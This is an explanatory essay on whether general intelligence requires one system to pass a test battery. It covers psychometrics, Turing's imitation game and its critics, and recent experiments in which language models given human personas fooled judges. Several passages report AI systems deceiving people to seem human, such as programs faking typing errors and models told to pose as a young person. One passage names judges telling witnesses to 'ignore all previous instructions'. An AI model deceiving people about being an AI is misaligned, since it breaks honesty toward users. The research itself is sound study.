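# Whether general intelligence requires one system to pass a whole battery of tests

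## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that has this ability at roughly human level. Researchers disagree about how to recognise such a machine. One proposal is a battery, a set of tests chosen to cover many abilities, all of which a single system must pass. An older proposal is open conversation with a human judge.

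The battery proposal responds to the narrowness of AI programs, which was plain by the end of the 1990s. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. A vision system called ALVINN had steered a minivan for 98 percent of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States. A program called PROVERB solved crosswords better than most people do. None of these programs could do what the others did, and Deep Blue could not even play checkers. Some computer scientists thought their field had lost sight of its original aim and adopted the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to return to it, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the phrase as a put-down of everyone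 whose goals were narrower. She adds that many of those narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

So a field can have a machine for every test and still have no machine for all of them. The two situations are easy to confuse because the sentences that describe them use nearly the same words:

- For every test there is some system that passes it. (In symbols: ∀t ∃s, s passes t.)
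- There is some system that passes every test. (In symbols: ∃s ∀t, s passes t.)

Take three invented programs and three tests.

| | Chess | Understanding a story | Finding a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | pass | fail | fail |
| Reader | fail | pass | fail |
| Rover | fail | fail | pass |

Every column contains a pass, so for every test some system passes it. No row contains three passes, so no system passes every test. A collection of the best systems for each test does not amount to a general system. If we add a fourth program, Plodder, that barely passes all three tests, the stronger statement that some system passes every test becomes true. A specialist still beats Plodder on each test, so a general system does not have to be the best at any of them.

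If some system passes every test, then every test has some system that passes it, but every test can have a system that passes it without any one system passing them all. *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers*, a logic handout from the University of Washington, gives a more extreme pair of statements with the same form. "Everything is identical to something" is trivially true, since each thing is identical to itself. But "there is something that everything is identical to" could be true only in a world with one object.

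The table leaves open what counts as one system. If Rook, Reader and Rover were put in one box, with a switch that recognises which test has arrived and runs the right program, the box would pass all three. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar case in which two people taking turns could pass a test of conversation, though we would be very reluctant to credit the pair with a joint mind. Anyone who insists on one system therefore needs a rule about what may go inside the box, and the logic does not supply it.

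### Three demands in one standard

The battery standard has three requirements. Breadth means that the tests must cover many different abilities. The pass-every-part rule means that a system must pass every test, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. The one-system requirement means that the same system must take all the tests.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks for AI agents, includes all three at the top of its generality scale. An agent at the bottom level has mastered one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. An agent at the top level can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks in all domains.

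But a standard can include some demands and drop others. Suppose a journalist keeps a list of the tests on which some machine or other has matched people, and announces AGI when the list is complete. That standard requires breadth and a pass on every test, but it doesn't require one system to pass them all, so Rook, Reader and Rover would meet it jointly. A general game playing competition in 2005 strictly required one system. Each entrant was a single program that received the rules of a game at the start of a match and had to play without human help. The tests were all games, though, and whichever program won the most games won the final round, so an entrant could fail at some and still win.

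Averages are the commonest way to keep breadth and one system while dropping the pass-every-part rule. A system that scores 100 on nine tests and 0 on the tenth averages 90. A system that scores 85 on all ten averages 85, and so ranks lower, even though it is the only one of the two that can do everything. Psychologists would say that the average permits compensation. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this complaint about the AGI score of 2025, an average over ten abilities: exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. (The complaint has no force at the very top of the scale. An average of 100 out of 100 is only possible with 100 on every part, so compensation matters for every score short of that.)

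### Why psychologists use batteries

Psychologists had been giving people batteries of tests for most of a century before anyone proposed such batteries for AGI, and not all of the psychologists' reasons for using them apply to machines.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are quite different. Researchers have found this pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, in many populations and with many sets of tests. Spearman proposed that a single underlying quantity, the general factor or g, accounts for it. To estimate g, a statistician looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this sum typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the total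 variance.

A figure like that follows from simple arithmetic. If K tests all correlate at the same value r, the best single sum captures a share (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With ten tests and correlations of 0.4, this is (1 + 3.6)/10, or 46 percent. So fairly modest correlations produce a large general factor, but more than half of the differences between people remain unexplained. This is the practical case for a battery. A score on one test mixes a person's general standing with whatever is peculiar to that test. Adding up ten scores lets the peculiarities cancel out, and the separate scores show where the person is unusually strong or weak.

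Researchers disagree about what g is. It may be a real feature of the brain, such as speed or efficiency of processing, or it may be a by-product. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them. On a more recent account, different abilities become correlated because they help one another grow during childhood. In both cases, the statistical factor would exist without a single general ability behind it. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and tells Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. She argues that abilities can conflict with each other. Young children, for example, are fast, flexible learners, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners.

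Beneath g come the more specific abilities, and the best-known way of sorting them is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and a large number of narrow ones, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. A common list of the broad abilities has ten:

- acquired knowledge
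- reasoning about new problems (fluid reasoning)
- quantitative knowledge
- reading and writing
- short-term memory
- long-term storage and retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed
- speed of reaction and decision

The number ten is a convention. The review *Giftedness* counts eight broad abilities in Carroll's 1993 scheme and sixteen in a later update, and *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that leading CHC researchers now allow perhaps twenty. Treating CHC as a single theory is also partly a convention. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name in 1999, for convenience, while two test batteries were in development. Carroll thought g might well have a biological basis, while Horn held that it was only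 a statistical abstraction, and both were unhappy that the name implied they had agreed. Critics have also called the theory circular, because its supporters used it to design tests and then used data from those tests to confirm it. McGrew concedes this for the early years but thinks later work has answered the criticism, including an analysis of six separate batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests.

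That is decent evidence about how human abilities group together, but a much weaker basis for deciding what a machine must pass. People meet the one-system requirement automatically, since the same person sits the whole battery, and the correlations let a tester infer abilities that the battery doesn't cover. Batteries that different psychologists built independently give general factors that correlate above 0.95, so for people it hardly matters which good battery one picks. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, which played chess but had no other abilities. Mitchell makes the same point about the school and professional exams that developers like to give to language models: a machine with a given score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score could do. Without the correlations, a tester has to test a machine for each ability in question, and this is the best argument for a long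 battery and a pass on each part.

The battery standard for AGI borrows psychologists' tests but uses the word "general" in a different sense. In psychology, as Krakauer stresses, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities and not simply how many abilities there are. These correlations are calculated across a population, so a school could show a strong general factor even if no pupil passed every test. The battery standard instead concerns one test-taker's results. If only one machine existed and it passed every test, there would be no correlation to calculate, but most people would still call the machine general. With dozens of AI models to compare, researchers can look for a general factor among machines, and several have.

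### What a pass would establish

The Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper, is an older alternative to a battery of tests. A judge holds text conversations with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is the machine. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing meant that a machine can think if it misleads judges often enough.

Under either standard, passing can be what makes a system generally intelligent, or only evidence that it is. A driving test works in both ways. Passing legally makes someone a qualified driver, and it is also evidence that they can drive safely, though some people pass and drive badly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses its battery to define general intelligence. It describes AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and says that a score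 of 100 percent on its ten abilities signifies AGI. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) treats tests as evidence. For Wang, intelligence is the capacity to acquire skills, but a tester can only set particular problems, which call on particular skills. Any choice of problems brings in some bias, so no test is conclusive, though each adds evidence.

If the battery defines AGI, it makes no sense to object that a system passed without being "really" general. A critic has to argue that the definition describes something other than general intelligence. If the battery is evidence of AGI, a critic can accept the definition and dispute the test, for instance by showing that the system had seen the answers in training. Psychologists would call this second objection a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed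 to measure.

A disagreement about definitions can look like one about facts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was tested against five families of definition. It succeeded under definitions based on task performance and failed under three other families, including the psychometric one and the one based on skill acquisition. The evidence did not settle whether it met economic definitions. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things and more data about the same systems would not make the verdicts agree.

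The other distinction is between necessary and sufficient conditions. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog, since every dog is a mammal, but it is not sufficient. Being a poodle is sufficient but not necessary. A full definition has to give conditions that are both. People who discuss the Turing Test disagree about which kind of condition passing it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reads Turing as treating passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and therefore as not offering a definition. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, hold the reverse, that passing is necessary but not sufficient.

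Many objections work against only one of these roles. An intelligent alien might fail the Turing Test because it refuses to play games of pretence, which refutes the claim that passing is necessary but doesn't affect the claim that it is sufficient. If an unintelligent machine could pass by looking up stored replies, then passing is not sufficient, though it might still be necessary. A weaker position holds that a pass merely raises the probability that the machine is intelligent. A single imagined counterexample does much less damage to that position, and the strength of the evidence then depends on details such as the length of the conversation and the skill of the judge.

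The claim that any system which passes every part of a battery has general intelligence is a claim of sufficiency. A critic can challenge it by finding an important ability that the battery leaves out, or a system that passes by some trick. If the claim is instead that general intelligence requires one system to pass every part, it is a claim of necessity, and one clear case of a generally intelligent being, human or machine, that fails a part would refute it.

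## Turing's test: what sustained dialogue is meant to show

The Turing Test began as a variation on a party game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) describes an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often. He meant this to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

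Turing's paper does not make clear whether the judge knows that a machine may be playing. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford point out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that on a literal reading the judge is still comparing women with men and never thinks of machines. But in a 1952 BBC discussion, quoted by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Turing described a jury questioning a machine that pretends to be a man. Real men take some of the turns, so that jurors cannot safely answer "machine" every time. This is close to the usual version of the test, in which a judge has to tell a person from a machine.

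Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was only a prediction, though people often treat it as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of judges. Judges who guessed at random would be right half the time, so judges who are right 70 percent of the time can still tell the machine from the person fairly well. The game itself sets a higher standard, because judges must be wrong as often when the machine plays as when the man does.

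### A battery that the judge makes up

Turing thought that question and answer could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions move from poetry to arithmetic to chess within a few lines. The witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it has no talent for poetry. It takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. It solves a simple chess problem in fifteen seconds. Turing doesn't remark on the faulty sum, but later in the paper he says that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

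An open conversation amounts to a battery of tests that the judge composes on the spot and one candidate has to answer in full. The machine's builders don't know which fields will come up, so they cannot rely on preparing a specialist program for each test. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001) that this matters because there are always more ways to build something that does a fragment of what people do than to build something that does all of it. Far fewer mechanisms can play chess, discuss a sonnet and explain a joke than can play chess alone, so each extra field rules out some shortcuts. The breadth depends on the judge, though, and a judge who asks only about football has given a narrow test.

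Follow-up questions make the conversation more than a list of separate tests. Turing compares the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student has understood something or merely learnt it by heart. In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then says that Mr Pickwick is associated with Christmas, which is a winter's day. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

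That last answer draws on Dickens, the calendar, the way compliments work and what the machine said a moment before. Suppose the three specialists from the previous section, Rook, Reader and Rover, were behind the screen, with a switch to send each question to the right program. They would do well on a list of unrelated questions. But the Pickwick question doesn't fall within any one program's specialty, and whichever program received it would also need the rest of the conversation. Turing's game has no rule about what may be inside the machine, but it makes a set of unconnected specialists hard to hide.

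Unlike a test that requires a pass on every part, Turing's has no separate marks for poetry and chess, and the machine may decline a task, as its human rival may. But a single answer that no person would give, including one that is too good, can lose the game however good the other answers are. The machine therefore has to match the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

### Five minutes and two hours

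A short conversation can cover only a few subjects, with even less room for follow-up questions. At an ordinary speaking rate of 200 words a minute, the judge and candidate together say about 1,000 words in five minutes, and fewer if they type. A machine can fill much of that with evasions. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a program of about 200 lines, by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. When it found no keyword, it went back to an earlier remark containing the word "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. According to Block, the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

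The best-known attempt to write down a longer test comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says a computer will pass by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who says none will. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text, and each judge spends two hours with each candidate. The computer therefore faces six hours of questioning per trial, 72 times Turing's five minutes. A session consists of at least three trials. All the candidates may invent their life histories.

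To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. This is severe, because somebody has to come last. A fourth human in the computer's seat, no less convincing than the others, would fail the ranking condition some of the time. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014 for supposedly passing the Turing Test, The Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed nothing, since that event had used five-minute conversations and a 30 percent threshold. (Two-hour tests also appear in forecasting questions about AGI, alongside other requirements.)

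The number of conversations matters as well as their length. Shieber compares a judge to someone throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If most of the darts land on red, most of the board is probably red, and more throws make this more certain. A machine can be said to have a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If a judge samples k conversations at random, the probability that a machine without this capacity would respond sensibly in more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For nine conversations, the fewest that a session of the bet would give the computer, the probability calculated directly is about 9 percent.

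This is a good answer to the claim that a sample of talk can never show a capacity. But the answer assumes that the judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones. Real judges choose their questions, so a shrewd one will find weaknesses faster than random sampling would, and an incurious one may never find them.

### The lookup table

Block's own objection to the test is that a machine could pass it without any intelligence, however long the test and however good the judge. He imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge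 replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine never works anything out. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

To estimate the table's size, Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. The table would then hold (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. He also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Because only the judge's remarks add branches, n remarks require about 10¹⁵ⁿ stored replies. At Block's pace, the figures are as follows.

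| Judge's remarks | Length of test | Stored replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | about 5 minutes | 10⁶⁰ |
| 8 | about 10 minutes | 10¹²⁰ |
| 50 | 1 hour | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The replies to a single remark would fill about 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. For a five-minute test, the machine would need billions of times more replies than there are atoms in the Earth.

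This does not trouble Block, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly. That claim fails if it is even logically possible for an unintelligent machine to have the capacity. He adds that such a machine may be more physically feasible than it looks. Programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. The machine also needn't be perfect, since people in a long test would get bored and lose track of the conversation too.

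Shieber accepts that a lookup table could in principle pass the test, and asks how long a test it could pass in the physical universe. He assumes that storing one bit takes at least the smallest volume that physics allows, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. At that density, the accessible universe could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that covers every possible conversation doubles in size with each extra bit of conversation, so the longest conversation it could cover has log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or about 670, bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, so that is about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

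The limit grows only with the logarithm of the universe's capacity, so even enormous errors in estimating that capacity hardly matter. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. Block assumes slower talk and less variety per sentence than Shieber does, which makes his limit slightly longer. Physicists working on quantum gravity put the capacity of the universe nearer 10¹²⁰ bits, and in the table above a test reaches that number in about ten minutes.

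A memorizing machine the size of the universe would also need billions of years to fetch an answer. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber accounts for signal travel time, which reduces the longest test such a machine could pass to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

This calculation rules out a complete lookup table in practice, so anything that passes an open test of even half an hour must be doing something other than retrieving whole stored conversations. The calculation doesn't cover Block's hybrid of a small table and a bag of tricks, though, and Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, not that passing is sufficient for intelligence. The calculation also assumes that the judge is unpredictable, since the table has to be huge only because it must cover every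 conversation that might take place. If the builders know the questions in advance, a very small table will do. Shieber concludes that a transcript proves little to anyone except the judge, because nobody else can be sure that the questions were not arranged.

### Whether only a human could pass

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that a machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but argues that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He illustrates this with a story about an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test.

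French's judge prepares by polling ordinary people. The judge asks them to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expects most people to find the cereal name awful and the bear's name rather sweet, because the made-up words faintly echo real ones such as "ugly" and "cuddly". After 50 to 100 such questions, the judge compares each candidate's ratings with the poll averages and picks the closer match as the human. The questions can also use everyday words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places or pens as weapons, and people's answers reflect a lifetime of contact with these things. French calls such questions subcognitive because they probe associations below the level of conscious thought. He thinks they would expose even a being exactly like us except for having eyes on its knees,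 since crawling and wearing trousers would mean something different to it.

Whether a machine needs a human life to acquire these associations is an empirical question. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney reported that a simple program could give human-like answers by counting which words occur together in 350 million web pages. *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, a reply to Turney, found that the program failed on even simple examples, and attributed this to its inability to account for context and relations between concepts. The failure of one crude method is little evidence about systems that learn much more from text, and language models have since convinced judges that they were human in some five-minute versions of the test.

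Even if French is wrong about what text can teach, his seagull story still counts against the claim that passing is *necessary* for intelligence. A machine or a Martian could think well and still fail because it had odd opinions about teddy bears. Turing anticipated the objection that machines might think in a way very different from ours. He called it "very strong" and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does pass.

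French says the judge could not simply avoid subcognitive questions, because questions about analogies and categories, which any serious test of intelligence would include, draw on the same associations. This seems too pessimistic, since the trouble comes largely from asking the judge to identify the human. An examiner who marked answers for quality would have no reason to penalise an unusual rating of "Flugly", but could still mark a chess move or an explanation. Block considers a version in which the judge decides whether each candidate is as intelligent as an average person, and objects that it defines intelligence by somebody's opinion of intelligence. A battery with a fixed marking scheme partly avoids that objection, but the judge can no longer improvise.

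### The reward for deception

A machine must at least lie about being a machine to win Turing's game. Hayes and Ford argue that this makes the test a bad goal for AI research, because passing it requires "an artificial con artist". They cite the Loebner competition, an annual contest modelled on the test, where a winning program sometimes deliberately mistyped a word and then backspaced to correct it at human speed. Some judges there mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs. Hayes and Ford add that programs are often useful because of inhuman qualities, such as speed and accuracy, which a contestant has to hide.

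One reply is that the machine is lying about its history, not its abilities. Shieber contrasts a boy who pretends to have a cold with one who pretends to be fluent in Italian. The first can cough and stay in bed without being ill, but the second is fluent if he can keep up an hour of perfect Italian conversation, whatever he was trying to do. Harnad likewise insists that the test is not a trick, since a machine that passes must really be able to correspond as a person does, for a lifetime if necessary. This reply is convincing for a long test, but in a five-minute test, false typing errors can raise a program's score without improving its abilities. An honest machine, like the alien that refuses to play games of pretence, would fail a test of any length.

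Hayes and Ford make a more damaging criticism of the experiment's design. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, and psychologists learn early not to design an experiment to detect nothing. A pass could mean either that the machine is intelligent or that the judge didn't ask telling enough questions. In the original game, for instance, a judge who had read that American women tend to use more colour words than men would have a clue that other judges lacked.

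Repeating the test helps only up to a point. If judges were right in exactly half of 1,000 conversations, we could be fairly sure that judges like them would be right between 47 and 53 percent of the time, but we would not know how better-informed judges would do. Judges' standards also change over time. People once found Weizenbaum's program quite human, but Loebner judges dismissed many entrants as soon as they resembled it.

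Unskilled judges are a more practical reason than the lookup table to doubt that passing the test is sufficient to show intelligence, because such judges actually exist. The problem is worse for Turing's forecast, which concerned an *average* interrogator. The usual remedy is to choose better judges and give them more time, as Kurzweil and Kapor agreed to do, but nobody can show that the judges have thought of every revealing question.

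### What a conversation leaves out

Harnad objects that people can do much more than exchange words. He suggests enclosing a blue object with a letter to a pen-pal and asking for comments on it. A computer that only receives and sends text would be stuck. He therefore arranges Turing Tests in levels:

- **t1:** the system reproduces some fragment of human ability, such as chess. Harnad calls these systems toys and doesn't count them as candidates.
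- **T2:** it matches people in written correspondence, which is the ordinary Turing Test.
- **T3:** it is a robot that also matches people in seeing, handling and moving among things.
- **T4:** its internal workings also match ours.
- **T5:** it matches us in every physical respect, down to the molecules.

Harnad puts the right standard at T3. He asks the reader to imagine nine friends of forty years' standing, all of whom turn out to be man-made. Three match people only up to T3, three up to T4 and three up to T5. Which of them could we safely deprive of their civil rights? He expects the answer to be none, and infers that differences above T3 should not count against a candidate. (The Cognitive Decathlon, a later battery of tests, drew on this scheme.)

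Part of Harnad's case against T2 concerns minds more than abilities. He accepts a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces perfect replies to Chinese letters by following a program's instructions by hand. The person understands none of them, so Harnad concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding. This is irrelevant if general intelligence means doing well across a wide range of tasks, because the room has whatever abilities its replies demonstrate. The blue object is a better objection under that definition, because seeing and handling things are large parts of what people can do, and a text-only test can at most examine them indirectly.

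French replies that the indirect examination is enough. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) he argues that typed questions already reveal differences between bodies, so a test that is already too hard does not need harder versions. Harnad partly agrees, because he thinks coherent talk about real objects probably depends on having interacted with some. But if a machine could learn from text alone how people describe a blue object, it might pass T2 without being able to find one on a table. Experiments are needed to show whether this can happen, and testing a given machine's perception directly would settle the question for that machine more easily than arguing about what the use of words requires. T3 has a different problem, because a blind or paralysed person can be highly intelligent without having the full range of abilities it tests.

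### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Three of these objections count against the claim that passing is sufficient. Block's table shows that a pass does not logically guarantee intelligence, though Shieber's calculation makes the table irrelevant to any machine anyone could build. Hayes and Ford's point about judges applies to real machines, and is most serious when the conversation is short. Harnad's blue object shows that a pass in text would not establish abilities outside text, so a pass would not be sufficient if general intelligence includes perception and action.

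The claim that a machine must pass the test to be intelligent is even harder to defend, since two counterexamples refute it. In French's analogy, a test of flight that only seagulls can pass would fail airplanes, even though they fly. Similarly, an intelligent machine that was too honest to pretend to be human would fail Turing's test.

Shieber reports that the philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 for treating the test simply as a source of good inductive evidence. If a system passes two hours of questioning by a suspicious expert who changes the subject and returns to earlier answers, that is good evidence of wide verbal ability, whereas five minutes of small talk is poor evidence even if the judge is completely fooled.

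## What happened when language models took the Turing Test

For most of the test's history, these arguments were about imaginary machines, because real programs failed every serious version of it. That changed with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from statistical patterns in large amounts of writing. In an online game called "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and guessed which it was. They guessed correctly in 68 percent of all games but only 60 percent of games against a bot, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

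Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a public Turing test in 2023. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* reports that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 41 percent of games and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in 14 percent. They took ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, for a human in 27 percent. Real people were judged human only 63 percent of the time, because judges expected the bots to be good and so suspected everyone. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen treated ELIZA's higher score than GPT-3.5, a far more capable program, as some support for the view that the test is not a sensitive measure of intelligence.

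In their next experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time. That score is hard to interpret because each judge met one candidate at a time, so it depends partly on how suspicious the judges were in general. In the three-party version, the judge knows that exactly one of two witnesses is human, so a judge who cannot tell them apart will be right half the time. This version is probably harder for the machine, since the judge can compare it directly with a real person. Judges using it had correctly identified earlier language models more than 90 percent of the time.

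### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026; results first released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to question both. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The 1,023 games in the analysis had a median length of eight messages.

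Jones and Bergen gave all the language models a basic prompt, in which they told them that they were in a Turing Test and had to convince the judge that they were human. The prompt also included recent news and other facts that the human witnesses would know. For some games, Jones and Bergen added instructions to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona because it did best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

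| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had been guessing at random, ELIZA would also have scored about 50 percent. Its lower score partly answers Hayes and Ford's complaint about poor judges, though it shows only that these judges could spot a very weak machine.

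Jones and Bergen count both persona versions as passing because judges could not reliably pick out the real person. But judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so strictly speaking it was not indistinguishable from a person. Judges who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 percent of the time, which means they were responding to some real difference between the witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa's 56 percent is closer to indistinguishability, although it averages two rather different groups.

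Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem. If two people competed, the one with the livelier manner might win most of the time, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine. On their account, the judge compares each witness with an idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted the idea of a person better than most people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if somebody had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

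Later work confirms that the difference was in the text. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of transcripts from the experiment to software judges. The original human judges had been right in 55 percent of these games. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 percent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical regularities in wording, was right in 89 percent. When the machine had a persona, Opus fell to 59 percent and the human judges to 40, but GPTZero did about as well as before. The best software judges were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen those models' output in training. Statistical regularities in wording are a good way to identify a bot, but they are hardly evidence that it lacks some mental ability.

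### What the judges asked

Turing imagined questions about sonnets, sums and chess, but the judges in the experiment mostly made small talk, which appeared in 61 percent of games. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19 percent they asked outright whether the witness was human. They asked about knowledge and reasoning, including current events, in only 12 percent.

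The judges who did best typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a standard trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether these tactics helped or whether skilful judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love, so they can produce similar ones.

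When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style and the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who inferred that a witness was a person because it didn't know something any AI should know. This kind of reasoning even led some judges to take ELIZA for a person, including one who explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

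### Longer conversations and other judges

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a fifteen-minute limit and 205 new participants from Prolific. No one could finish early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent.

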